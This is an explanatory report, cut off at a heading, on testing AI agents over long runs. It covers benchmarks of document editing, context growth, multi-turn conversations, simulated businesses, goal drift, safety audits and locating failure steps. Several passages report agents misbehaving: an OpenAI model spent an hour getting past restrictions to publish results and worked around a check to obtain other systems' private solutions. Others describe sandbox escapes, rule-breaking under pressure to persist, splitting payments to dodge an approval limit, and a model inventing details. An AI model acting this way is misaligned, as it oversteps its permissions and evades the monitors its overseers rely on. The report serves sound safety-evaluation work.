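Every edit takes place in a new session with no record of earlier ones, so the context doesn't fill up and the model never sees its previous answers. Only the document carries over. Damage to it sometimes makes a later edit impossible because the material the edit refers to is gone. A language model used as a judge found this in about 8% of the edits it checked from the worst-scoring round trips. The rest of the late failure seems to come mainly from taking the same risk with each edit, although a mix of easy and hard documents could hide some increase in that risk.

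The risk of damage depends heavily on the edit. GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of the document when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, but 67% when the edits varied. The other three models in this comparison showed gaps of similar size. A model that handles an edit safely once will probably do so again, so a tester who lengthens a test by repeating the same edit will miss much of the damage. DELEGATE-52 also repeats some edits, since each document has only 5 to 10 pairs, and Laban and colleagues suspect that more varied work would produce larger losses.

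Tools did not help in this experiment. With a simple harness that could read and write files and run code, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% after 20 interactions, compared with 71.5% without tools. Three other GPT models also did worse with tools. The tools allowed targeted edits, but the models often rewrote whole files.

That is weak evidence of how a well-designed product would perform. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says that current production systems can reduce the damage by checking the work and using tools made for the domain. It doesn't give figures for the reduction, so the claim still needs testing. Counting the entries before and after each edit would be a simple check, but it would miss most of the damage in stronger models. Missing content accounts for only 22% to 27% of the damage done by the two Claude models, and the rest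 is content that is still there but wrong.

The damage also depends on the kind of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models did almost no lasting damage. Across all 52 domains, however, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11. Testing long editing jobs only on Python would therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

Round-trip scoring is also limited because it measures whether content survives but not how good the edit was. A model that does only part of an edit has less to undo, so it may score higher. The judge classified about one edit in six as partly done, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The method also excludes irreversible work, such as writing a summary.

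### A context that fills up

DELEGATE-52 keeps each session short, whereas *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives an agent one continuous run and increases how much it has to read. It adapts 15 tasks from Toolathlon, the set of realistic office jobs mentioned earlier. In one, the agent has to find a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program adds courses, announcements and emails.

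A script measures the size of an environment by making the tool calls needed to read everything relevant and counting the tokens they return. The sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five versions at each size, and each score is based on 75 runs. A run succeeds only if the final result is entirely correct. The last column of the table gives each model's best score at 128,000 tokens when the harness used a method of managing the context.

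| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 128,000, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 11% | 7% | 24% |

These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well handle larger environments. The general pattern is fairly clear, but its cause is less clear because several factors change at once.

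Larger environments require more work. A student with more courses has more exams to enter, and a single wrong entry fails the run. Opus made an average of 21 tool calls in the smallest environments and 78 at 128,000 tokens. If 16 times as much material meant only 16 times as many chances to make the same error, its success rate would fall from 96% in the smallest environments to about 52% at 128,000 tokens. The actual score was 34%, but the gap is too small to show that the agent also got worse at each part of the job. Opus failed only three of the 75 small tasks, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 89% to 99%. The prediction for 128,000 tokens then ranges from 15% to 88%, which easily includes the actual score.

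Some runs also outgrew the model's context window, and the harness then kept only the most recent part. Opus had a window of 200,000 tokens in this test and DeepSeek had one of 130,000, so in large environments they lost material and had to look it up again. In 256,000-token environments, Opus used an average of 1.8 million tokens per run. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had much larger windows, and their average runs stayed well within them. Their scores fell too, so overflow can't be the whole explanation.

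The trajectories show that some agents also failed because they stopped searching too soon. Zeng and colleagues describe one that had to find certain products in an online shop. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. This seems to be common in large environments. When the environment doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, the text that GPT-5.2 got back from its tools grew by only about 12%, to less than half of what the script had counted. An agent can process some data in code without reading it all, but many of these agents probably left pages unopened that they needed, and a better memory wouldn't fix that.

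Other runs failed although the agent had found what it needed. In one, it correctly retrieved a machine's vibration reading of 1.61, which was within the normal range, but then wrote 2.46 into its own code and reported the machine as faulty. In another, the agent changed the column names of an existing file despite instructions to keep them. Zeng and colleagues say such failures are rare when the context is short. To check whether length causes them, a tester could restart the agent just before the mistake, with the same reading in a short context.

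Managing the context better recovers part of the loss. The most reliable method was programmatic tool calling, which keeps intermediate results out of the context. At 128,000 tokens, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 39% to 49% and DeepSeek's from 11% to 24%. But even the best methods recovered only a fifth to a third of the points that the four models had lost compared with their scores in the smallest environments. Those fractions are slightly inflated because they come from picking the best of several methods after seeing the results.

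Programmatic tool calling saves space in the context, but it also prevents the agent from stopping early. A script that fetches every page of a product list won't stop after the first 100. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a crowded context caused the failure.

Simply deleting old tool results made almost no difference, adding one or two successes in 75 runs. This was a weak test for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because the harness began deleting at 200,000 tokens and their average runs without deletion were only 141,000 and 101,000 tokens long. In many runs it may never have deleted anything. For DeepSeek, the harness began deleting at 100,000 tokens, well below the length of the average run, and deletion still added only one success.

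A more elaborate harness can lower an agent's score. Opus fell from 34% to 27% when it ran in Anthropic's agent software, which let it launch sub-agents. In some runs, Opus sent sub-agents to collect quiz details without giving them the tools to do so, and later made up some of the details. Testers can't assume that context management developed for one product will help in another, so they have to test the agent in the harness that people will use.

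### Information that arrives in pieces

A model can also go wrong because it receives important information too late. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions from existing benchmarks into parts. One is a school maths problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before he is ready, then gives his rate, his target and the melting in later messages.

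As a control, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces in a single message, because rewriting an instruction in pieces might lose information. If a model succeeds with the single message but fails with several, the failure comes from spreading the information across messages rather than from the rewording.

The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. The paper also reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or 28% in relative terms. The two percentages presumably differ because the paper averages over tasks and models in different ways. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models that received the information gradually had several chances to succeed,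 but they still did worse.

Most of the decline was in reliability. Laban and colleagues compared each model's best and worst attempts at the same task. The best attempts were only slightly worse than when the task came in a single message, but the gap between best and worst grew a great deal. Models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then stick to it when new information contradicted it. A tester who runs each conversation once could easily miss the drop in reliability, because one good attempt is weak evidence that the next will also be good.

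In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported a re-test by Laban's team on newer models. The average loss in accuracy was 33%, down from 39% in the earlier test. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. The six-point overall improvement is small for several generations of models, and it is only a rough guide to progress because the two averages come from different sets of models.

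Researchers disagree about the cause of this loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. A model can reasonably read "How long before Jay's ready?" as a request for an answer now, even though the user plans to say more. The small fall in the best attempts fits this view. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) also supports it: training a model to hold back from answering when it lacked information raised its score on these tests from 62.6% to 75.1%. If misreading the user is the main cause, a larger context window or better memory would do little to prevent the loss.

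These conversations have no tools, and another language model plays the user, so the 33% isn't an estimate of how often agents fail. The loss also appears in conversations of only two turns, so a short test can find it. The important factor is when the information arrives. Agents get much of their information from tool results, and a long run gives late results more chances to contradict early assumptions. A tester can check for this by giving an agent the same facts at the start of one run and halfway through another. If the agent fails only in the second, it probably isn't revising its plan.

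Laban's team recommends that when a conversation has gone wrong, the user ask for a summary of all the requests so far and start a new conversation with it. A harness can do something similar for an agent, but if the model has misunderstood the task, its summary may include the misunderstanding.

### Strategy when results come late

In the experiments so far, there is a correct answer and the agent can often check its work straight away. A business decision may take months to show its effect, and by then many other things have changed. Suppose an agent that runs a software company halves its prices on day 10. Sales rise on day 11, support costs rise on day 40, and the company runs out of money on day 120. The decision looks good for the first month, so the agent would score well on a 30-day test.

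*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a startup over 500 days. The agent sets prices, marketing and budgets by writing Python code, and can consult the company's databases and social media. The market changes, the agent sees only part of it, and the data are noisy. Decisions affect each other and often have delayed consequences.

In results from June 2026, most of the leading models struggled to reach day 500 without going bankrupt, even in their best runs. This suggests that success on well-defined tasks doesn't carry over easily to running something for a long time.

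CEO-Bench doesn't show why the companies fail, because Chen and colleagues deliberately test planning, information gathering and adaptation together, as a real job would. An agent that goes bankrupt may have forgotten what it tried before, misread its data, or chosen a poor strategy on day 1 and followed it perfectly. Better memory would not prevent the last of these, which would be an early error with a late effect.

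Two changes to such a simulation would help separate the causes. A tester could let a competent person or program run the company until day 250 and then hand it to a fresh agent. If the fresh agent does well, agents that run the company from the start are probably failing because of their early decisions or their crowded context. The tester could also keep all 500 days but make the consequences of each decision arrive the next day. If the agent then stays solvent, it was struggling with the delay rather than the number of decisions.

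In *Vending-Bench* (February 2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is deliberately very simple, so a failure over a long period is more likely to come from losing track than from a lack of skill. Backlund and Petersson found that agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Models have changed so much since then that the paper is better evidence that this failure exists than of how common it is now.

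A more recent benchmark, *AutoVend* (2026), makes the job harder. One agent manages 20 vending machines in places such as factories, offices and campuses, all supplied from a shared warehouse. Every restocking visit costs money and takes time, so the agent has to decide in advance where the stock should go. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that follows fixed rules for managing stock.

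The fixed-rule program used no language model and did better than most of the agents, so their poor results can't be blamed on an impossible task. But the program follows the same rule throughout a run, and a fixed rule may suit stock control particularly well. Its success doesn't show whether the agents lacked a good strategy or had one and failed to keep to it. Comparing their results with the program's week by week would give some indication. A steady gap would suggest a poor strategy, and a growing one would suggest that the agents got worse or that their early choices did harm later.

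Such simulations also produce very little data per step. A 500-day run produces one final result, the balance, which depends partly on luck, whereas the same number of steps spent on shorter tasks could produce dozens. A tester should repeat the simulation several times and record intermediate results, such as stock levels and cash each month.

### Hundreds of tool calls

A run can also be long because the agent has a lot to find out. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), agents have to discover the hidden rules of an environment by experimenting. An experiment may rule out one explanation and suggest another, so the agent has to remember what it has tried and decide what to try next. Runs average more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens in the standard setting, and more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens in the heaviest.

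UltraHorizon's runs are long in a different way from LOCA-bench's. The heaviest UltraHorizon runs use roughly 500 tokens per tool call, while GPT-5.2 used about 2,900 in LOCA-bench's environments of 128,000 tokens. An agent can therefore fail in UltraHorizon after hundreds of decisions without reading a large document, and it can fail in LOCA-bench after a few dozen calls. Testers may need both benchmarks to learn how an agent copes with long runs, because good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other.

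Agents scored consistently lower than people in UltraHorizon, but this doesn't show that the length of the tasks caused the gap. People might also be better than agents at discovering a hidden rule in ten tries. To attribute the gap to length, one would have to test both on short versions with equally difficult rules and check whether the gap widens as the tasks get longer.

Another useful test is to stop an agent after 200 calls and give its notes to a fresh copy. If the copy finishes the job more often than the original does, the notes are adequate and the long history was hurting the original's performance. If the copy does equally badly, the agent may have recorded the wrong things or may not know how to find the rule. Giving another copy correct notes written by a person would distinguish these two possibilities.

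## Unsafe actions in long runs

A safety test that uses only short runs may miss a harmful action that an agent takes rarely, even though the agent will take it quite often in long runs.

### How a short test misses a rare action

Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action once in every 10,000 steps on average, and a tester watches 300 runs of 20 steps each. The test covers 6,000 steps, so the chance of seeing no unsafe action is

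(1 − 0.0001)^6,000 ≈ 55%.

A company then gives the agent jobs of 2,000 steps. The chance that one of these jobs contains at least one unsafe action is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 ≈ 18%.

The agent is therefore more likely than not to get through all 300 test runs without an unsafe action, but it will take an unsafe action in nearly a fifth of its real jobs.

The problem in this example is that the tester watched too few steps. Three runs of 2,000 steps would also show nothing 55% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe action, the tester needs about 30,000 steps, which could be 1,500 short runs or 15 long ones. (The section on planning tests covers what a tester can conclude from runs without failures.)

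Short runs can replace long ones in this way only if the rate of unsafe actions per step is constant. The rate may rise during a run, for instance because the agent loses track of an instruction or runs out of permitted ways to do the job. If an agent never acts unsafely in its first 100 steps but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so at each later step, about 17% of its 2,000-step runs will contain an unsafe action, but none of its 20-step runs will. The rate may also fall. For example, an agent might take risks only while setting up its workspace, when it changes permissions and deletes old files. If the 1-in-10,000 chance applies only to the first 20 steps, about 0.2% of runs of 20 steps or more will contain an unsafe action, and the constant-rate formula's estimate for a 2,000-step run will be about 90 times too high.

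Steps may also be the wrong thing to count, because an agent that spends 2,000 steps reading has little opportunity to delete anything. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, count "safety-critical opportunities" instead, the points in a run where the agent could break a safety rule. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, given any safe history up to that point, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least

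1 − (1 − ε)^n.

This holds even if the opportunities aren't independent, because each one multiplies the chance that the run is still safe by at most 1 − ε.

Shen and colleagues also prove that a violation is certain to happen eventually if the minimum chances at successive opportunities add up to infinity, but this may take a very long run. For example, if the chance is 1% at the first opportunity, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, the sum is infinite, but the chance of a violation within 1,000 opportunities is only about 7%. A tester therefore needs to know the risk over the number of opportunities in a real job.

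### What OpenAI found in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, but paused access after it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had not captured.

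In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post the results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's documentation called for a public submission. The model followed the documentation, spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that separated it from the outside world, and published its results. Earlier models had given up on publishing. A test that stopped the run after half an hour would have recorded no publication, though a scorer who read the trajectory might have noticed the attempts.

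In another incident, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the check. It openly described what it was doing, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI used the incidents to write new adversarial tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It says that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, rather than one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

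To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that a test should match the kinds of runs that occur in real use, including their length. The first incident is a good argument for this. Many short runs can reveal an action that occurs rarely and at a constant rate, but they can't reveal one that an agent manages only after an hour of trying.

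The case is much weaker evidence about how well the remedies work. The account is OpenAI's own, and it includes no rates. OpenAI reports several weeks without serious incidents, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the model took. The replay could include only failures that staff already knew about. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, because of randomness and because OpenAI couldn't recreate the original environments exactly. OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the controls together, so people outside the company can't tell how much each contributed.

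This behaviour has also occurred outside OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact according to the company. Anthropic has also published some rates, which Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They come from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by leaving a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The article doesn't break these rates down by run length.

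### Agents that won't stop

OpenAI attributes its model's behaviour partly to persistence, the tendency to keep trying until the task is done. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of persistence in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, using three tasks that an agent can't complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent has to release a new version of a piece of software, but the release manager hasn't given the required approval. The agent can always stop and report the problem, which counts as safe.

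To make agents more persistent, Lee and colleagues told them to see the task through and reminded them each time they tried to stop, up to six times. Across four models, violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs. The one commercial model went from no violations in 48 runs to 13. Many agents therefore behaved safely when they could stop early but broke the rule when the harness kept them going.

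The kind of supervision also affected how often agents broke the rule. In the three open-weight models, the persistent agents broke it in 68.8% of runs when left alone, 65.3% when a simulated user said he trusted them, and 41.7% when the user asked for the reasons behind each action before letting them continue. The last rate is close to the 38.9% for agents without the added persistence. A tester whose simulated user asks careful questions may therefore underestimate the risk in a workplace where nobody asks them.

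These rates don't apply to ordinary work, since most tasks can be done within the rules. The experiment also can't separate the effect of more steps from the pressure of being told to finish. But impossible tasks do occur. Lee and colleagues argue that OpenAI's model faced one when it tried to publish its results, as did the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. A safety suite should probably include some impossible tasks, with enough steps for the agent to get past its first refusal.

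### Permitted actions that add up

Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to $1,000 without approval. The agent receives a bill for $4,500 and pays it in five instalments of $900. A scorer that judges each action separately would pass all five payments and miss the violation, because only the total, which nobody approved, exceeds the limit.

OpenAI makes the same point about the model's attempt to get other systems' solutions, where each step could look acceptable by itself. It recommends asking what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. This matters more in long runs, because an agent can spread an action over more steps, deliberately or not.

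To catch such cases, a scorer has to track the whole run and apply rules to totals and outcomes. In the payment example, it would add up everything paid to each supplier. It has to check both the trajectory and the final state, because the harm from five permitted payments may show only in the balance.

Shen and colleagues score runs with two programs. One checks whether the agent followed the required safety procedure, and the other checks whether the final state is safe. A completed run counts as safe only if it passes both. They also keep a separate category for runs that fail at the task and break a safety rule on the way. Checking only completed tasks would miss these runs. Programs can check only the rules that someone thought to write down, so a person or a model also needs to read some trajectories. The next section discusses how to label them.

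*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends reporting where in a run violations happen and how many runs contain at least one. Ten violations in 100 runs of 100 steps each is a rate of one per 1,000 steps, whether they all happened in one run (1% of runs unsafe) or in ten different runs (10% unsafe). The survey also suggests recording the number of steps before the first violation. Short runs are an efficient test if most first violations come within ten steps, but almost useless if most come after step 500.

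### Rules that the agent stops following

OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs but gave no figures. Shen and colleagues tested something similar. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to continue the cleanup but doesn't repeat the approval rule, which still applies and is still in the agent's context.

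They built 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files and other work. Each has four versions, which vary whether the conversation before the task resumes is short or long, and whether there is a reminder of the rule when it resumes. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, reminder | Short, no reminder | Long, reminder | Long, no reminder |
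|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

For these models, a long history and the lack of a reminder did much harm only in combination. This suggests that the agents could follow the rule but failed to apply it when it was far back in the conversation. The exception among the seven models tested was the small Llama-3.1-8B, which broke the rule in 17.5% of long runs even with a reminder, but it could hardly do the tasks at all.

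The long histories spanned 56 to 160 turns but had only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window, so the rule was still in the context. The histories were also mostly conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after 160 steps of actual work, which produce far more text.

One system stores safety rules, puts the relevant ones back into the context when a task resumes, and checks each action before it takes effect. It reduced GPT-5.5's rate from 12.4% to zero. For the small Qwen model, restoring the rules without checking the actions reduced the rate from 31.1% to 4.3%. When an agent breaks a rule late in a run, a tester can diagnose the failure by restarting the agent just before the violation and repeating the rule. If the agent then behaves safely, it had probably stopped applying the rule.

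### Keeping to an assigned goal

An agent may also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions might say to minimise the carbon emissions of the firm's portfolio, but first to pursue profit until the firm reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the firm had reached that size and return to its original goal. The researchers varied the length of the first phase and measured how much of the agent's later investment went to companies that didn't fit the original goal, and how many shares in such companies it failed to sell.

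All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, but some drifted far more than others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at avoiding new shares of the wrong kind, so scoring only their purchases would have underestimated the drift.

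Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agent drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced only the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as the models in the running-sum experiment repeated their own mistakes. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

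Newer models resist drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same simulation for 30 steps, with messages that pushed them toward the wrong goal. The models showed almost no drift. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction.

A longer history made this worse. When GPT-4o mini's first phase had lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned fully to the right goal within ten steps. When it had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The others mostly recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could also be called unfinished work. Either way, an operator who has a cheap model start a job and a stronger one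 finish it should test the handover, because testing the stronger model from a clean start may not reveal the problem.

Coding agents' behavior can change within far fewer requests. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing rule about how to write the code. Comments in the code argued against the rule. In one setting, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of ten runs at the first request and in all ten by the ninth. The order of the requests was random, so harder requests at the end can't explain the increase. But the agent had also seen more of the comments by then, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a longer run from that of repeated persuasion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule in the same setting.

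The rule in that setting told the agent to skip a security check to save time, so GPT-5 mini broke it by writing safer code. Whether this counts as an unsafe action depends on whether the tester cares more about obedience or harm. Other violations were clearly harmful. For example, under similar pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 violated its instructions by exporting personal data without anonymising it.

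### How long alignment audits run

Developers and researchers also use automated audits to look for many kinds of bad behaviour at once. In Petri, an audit tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and invents the tool results, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript. These conversations are short compared with a long agent run. *AuditBench* (2026) allows up to 15 turns, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allows 30.

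Enough short audits may still find rare behaviour. With 1,500 audits of 30 turns, a tester would have about a 99% chance of seeing an action that happens once in 10,000 turns. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which should make it more frequent. But 30-turn audits can't reveal behaviour that begins at turn 200, however many are run.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) directly compares two audit lengths. It tests whether removing certain training examples makes a model behave better after fine-tuning. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more concerning behaviour.

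| Version of GPT-4.1 | Up to 10 turns | Up to 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.67 | 2.82 |
| Fine-tuned on all examples | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| Fine-tuned after forecast-based filtering | 2.98 | 2.91 |

The filtering seemed to do slightly more harm than good at 10 turns and to help at 30. But the two fine-tuned versions differ by only about 0.05 points at either length, so the reversal could easily be chance. The gap between the original model and the one fine-tuned on all examples also halved in the longer audits, mainly because the original model's score got worse. Audit length did change the results here, but longer audits didn't make every problem look bigger.

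Developers' pre-release audits can be larger. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigating model can rewind or restart a conversation, so a session may contain many more turns than any one conversation the tested model sees. A tester who wants to know about long runs needs the number of turns in each of those conversations.

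Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports single-turn and multi-turn safety tests separately. The model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. These results don't show that the number of turns caused the difference, because the weak points were in different subjects. However, a developer who ran only single-turn tests could have missed the decline on surveillance and influence operations.

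Testers can study behaviour late in a run without generating a whole new run by starting from a recorded one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts with a transcript of real work and lets an auditor continue it for several turns, which can reveal behaviour that a single added request cannot. The choice of transcript matters, though, because in Menon and colleagues' experiments a history written by a weaker model was enough to make some agents abandon their goal.

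## Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a long run fails, the tester has to work out which of its dozens or hundreds of steps caused the failure. That step often comes long before the one where the problem shows.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to copy its 10,000 orders from an old database to a new one, delete the old database once the copy is complete, and write a sales report. There is no backup, and the run fails after 40 steps.

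| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Reads the documentation and looks through the old database |
| 6 | Exports the orders to a file, but leaves out 800 marked "archived" because it takes them for duplicates |
| 7–20 | Loads the file into the new database and corrects some dates |
| 21 | Deletes the old database |
| 22–29 | Collects what it needs for the sales report and writes it |
| 30 | Compares the report with the accountant's total, which is higher |
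| 31–40 | Runs the same search for the missing orders ten times, then gives up |

### Made, irrecoverable, visible

The agent made the error at step 6. It could have compared the two databases and exported the missing orders as late as step 20, but the deletion at step 21 made the loss permanent. The trajectory showed no sign of a problem until step 30. A step limit can also make an error permanent if it leaves too few steps for a repair.

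Each of these points has a different remedy. Clearer documentation might have prevented the wrong export. A harness that required a backup before any deletion would have kept the error recoverable, and counting the exported orders would have revealed it 24 steps earlier. Which step a tester picks also depends on their purpose. Someone asking why the report is wrong would pick step 6, while someone looking for unsafe actions would pick step 21, because the user allowed the deletion only once the copy was complete.

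Researchers who study failed trajectories mostly look for the step where the error was made, but they define it differently. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) uses the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired at the end, which is step 6. *FALAT* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have recovered the final outcome. Steps 6 and 21 both qualify, because at step 21 the agent would have found the gap if it had checked the copy before deleting. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prefers the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly and still introduced the error. If the shop's documentation had wrongly described archived orders as duplicates, that rule would probably select a step later than step 6. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review, focuses on when the failure became inevitable, which was at step 21.

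Two people can therefore read the same trajectory correctly and name different steps. A tester should record the step for each of the three points, or at least note which point the labels refer to.

### Checks on the state of the environment

The most reliable way to find the step where an error happened is to check the environment during the run as well as at the end. In the shop's case, a program could count the orders in the export file as soon as the agent creates it. The count would be 9,200 instead of 10,000, which would show that the error happened at step 6.

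Another check could test after every step that each order exists in at least one of the two databases. This check passes until step 21, so it finds the step after which the run could not recover, but not step 6. A tester who wants to find both steps needs both kinds of check.

If the harness saves the state after every step, the tester can also apply the second check afterwards by repeated halving. In a 40-step run, the tester checks the state after step 20, then after step 30 if that state is good or step 10 if it is bad, and so on. Six checks are enough. But this works only if a bad state stays bad. If an agent breaks something at step 8, repairs it at step 15 and breaks it again at step 33, the search could find the break at step 33 and miss the one at step 8.

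Intermediate checks also allow partial credit. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six subtasks with weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1, and score a run as

Σ *wᵢ* × (1 if the agent completed subtask *i* correctly, otherwise 0).

For a task about a program that makes too many database queries, finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.

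Carelessly defined subtasks can reward the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's tester gives 0.2 for the export, 0.3 for the new database, 0.2 for deleting the old one and 0.3 for the report. The failed run scores 0.2, all of it for the deletion. The tester should give that credit only if the new database was complete when the agent deleted the old one.

Partial scores still show roughly how far runs get. Runs on long tasks can fail early. In Khanal and colleagues' results, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended without completing a single subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

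### The failure rate at each step

One trajectory shows where one run failed. With many runs, a tester can ask whether some part of the job is especially risky, using

failure rate at step *t* = runs that fail at step *t* / runs that reach step *t*.

The denominator matters because fewer runs reach the later steps. A run that the harness cuts off at step 20 counts in the denominator for steps 1 to 20 but not for later steps.

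Suppose the shop's tester makes 200 runs with a token budget that stops many of them early. A run fails when it permanently loses an order, and the check on the two databases automatically identifies when that happened. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the budget stops runs only at the end of a group of ten steps and that no run can finish before step 40.

| Steps | Runs that start the group | Failures | Cut off at the end | Failure rate | Failures as a share of all 200 |
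|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 11–20 | 180 | 9 | 51 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 21–30 | 120 | 12 | 48 | 10% | 6% |
| 31–40 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 15% | 4.5% |

The risk triples between the first group and the last, although the last column makes it look roughly constant. The chance of getting through all 40 steps without losing an order is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 69%, so about 31% of runs would lose one if the budget stopped none of them. That estimate would be 20% if every cut-off run were counted as safe and about 75% if every one were counted as a failure.

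This estimate assumes that the runs the harness cut off were no riskier than those that continued. That may not hold under a token budget, because a confused agent often uses tokens faster. The tester can compare the cut-off runs with the others at the same step, for instance by the share of each group that had already exported an incomplete file.

The runs should also be of the same task. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a failure rate seem to fall because the hard tasks drop out.

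*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) shows where first errors occur in four existing benchmarks. On two that involve searching for information, many runs go wrong at the first step, often with an invalid tool call. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, first errors tend to come later, often when the agent breaks a policy or misreads a new request from the user. The paper reports the number of first errors at each position rather than the rate, so later positions can have fewer errors simply because fewer runs reach them. Failed runs on one of the search benchmarks average only about five steps, so few could have had a first error at step 15.

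### Automatic warning signs

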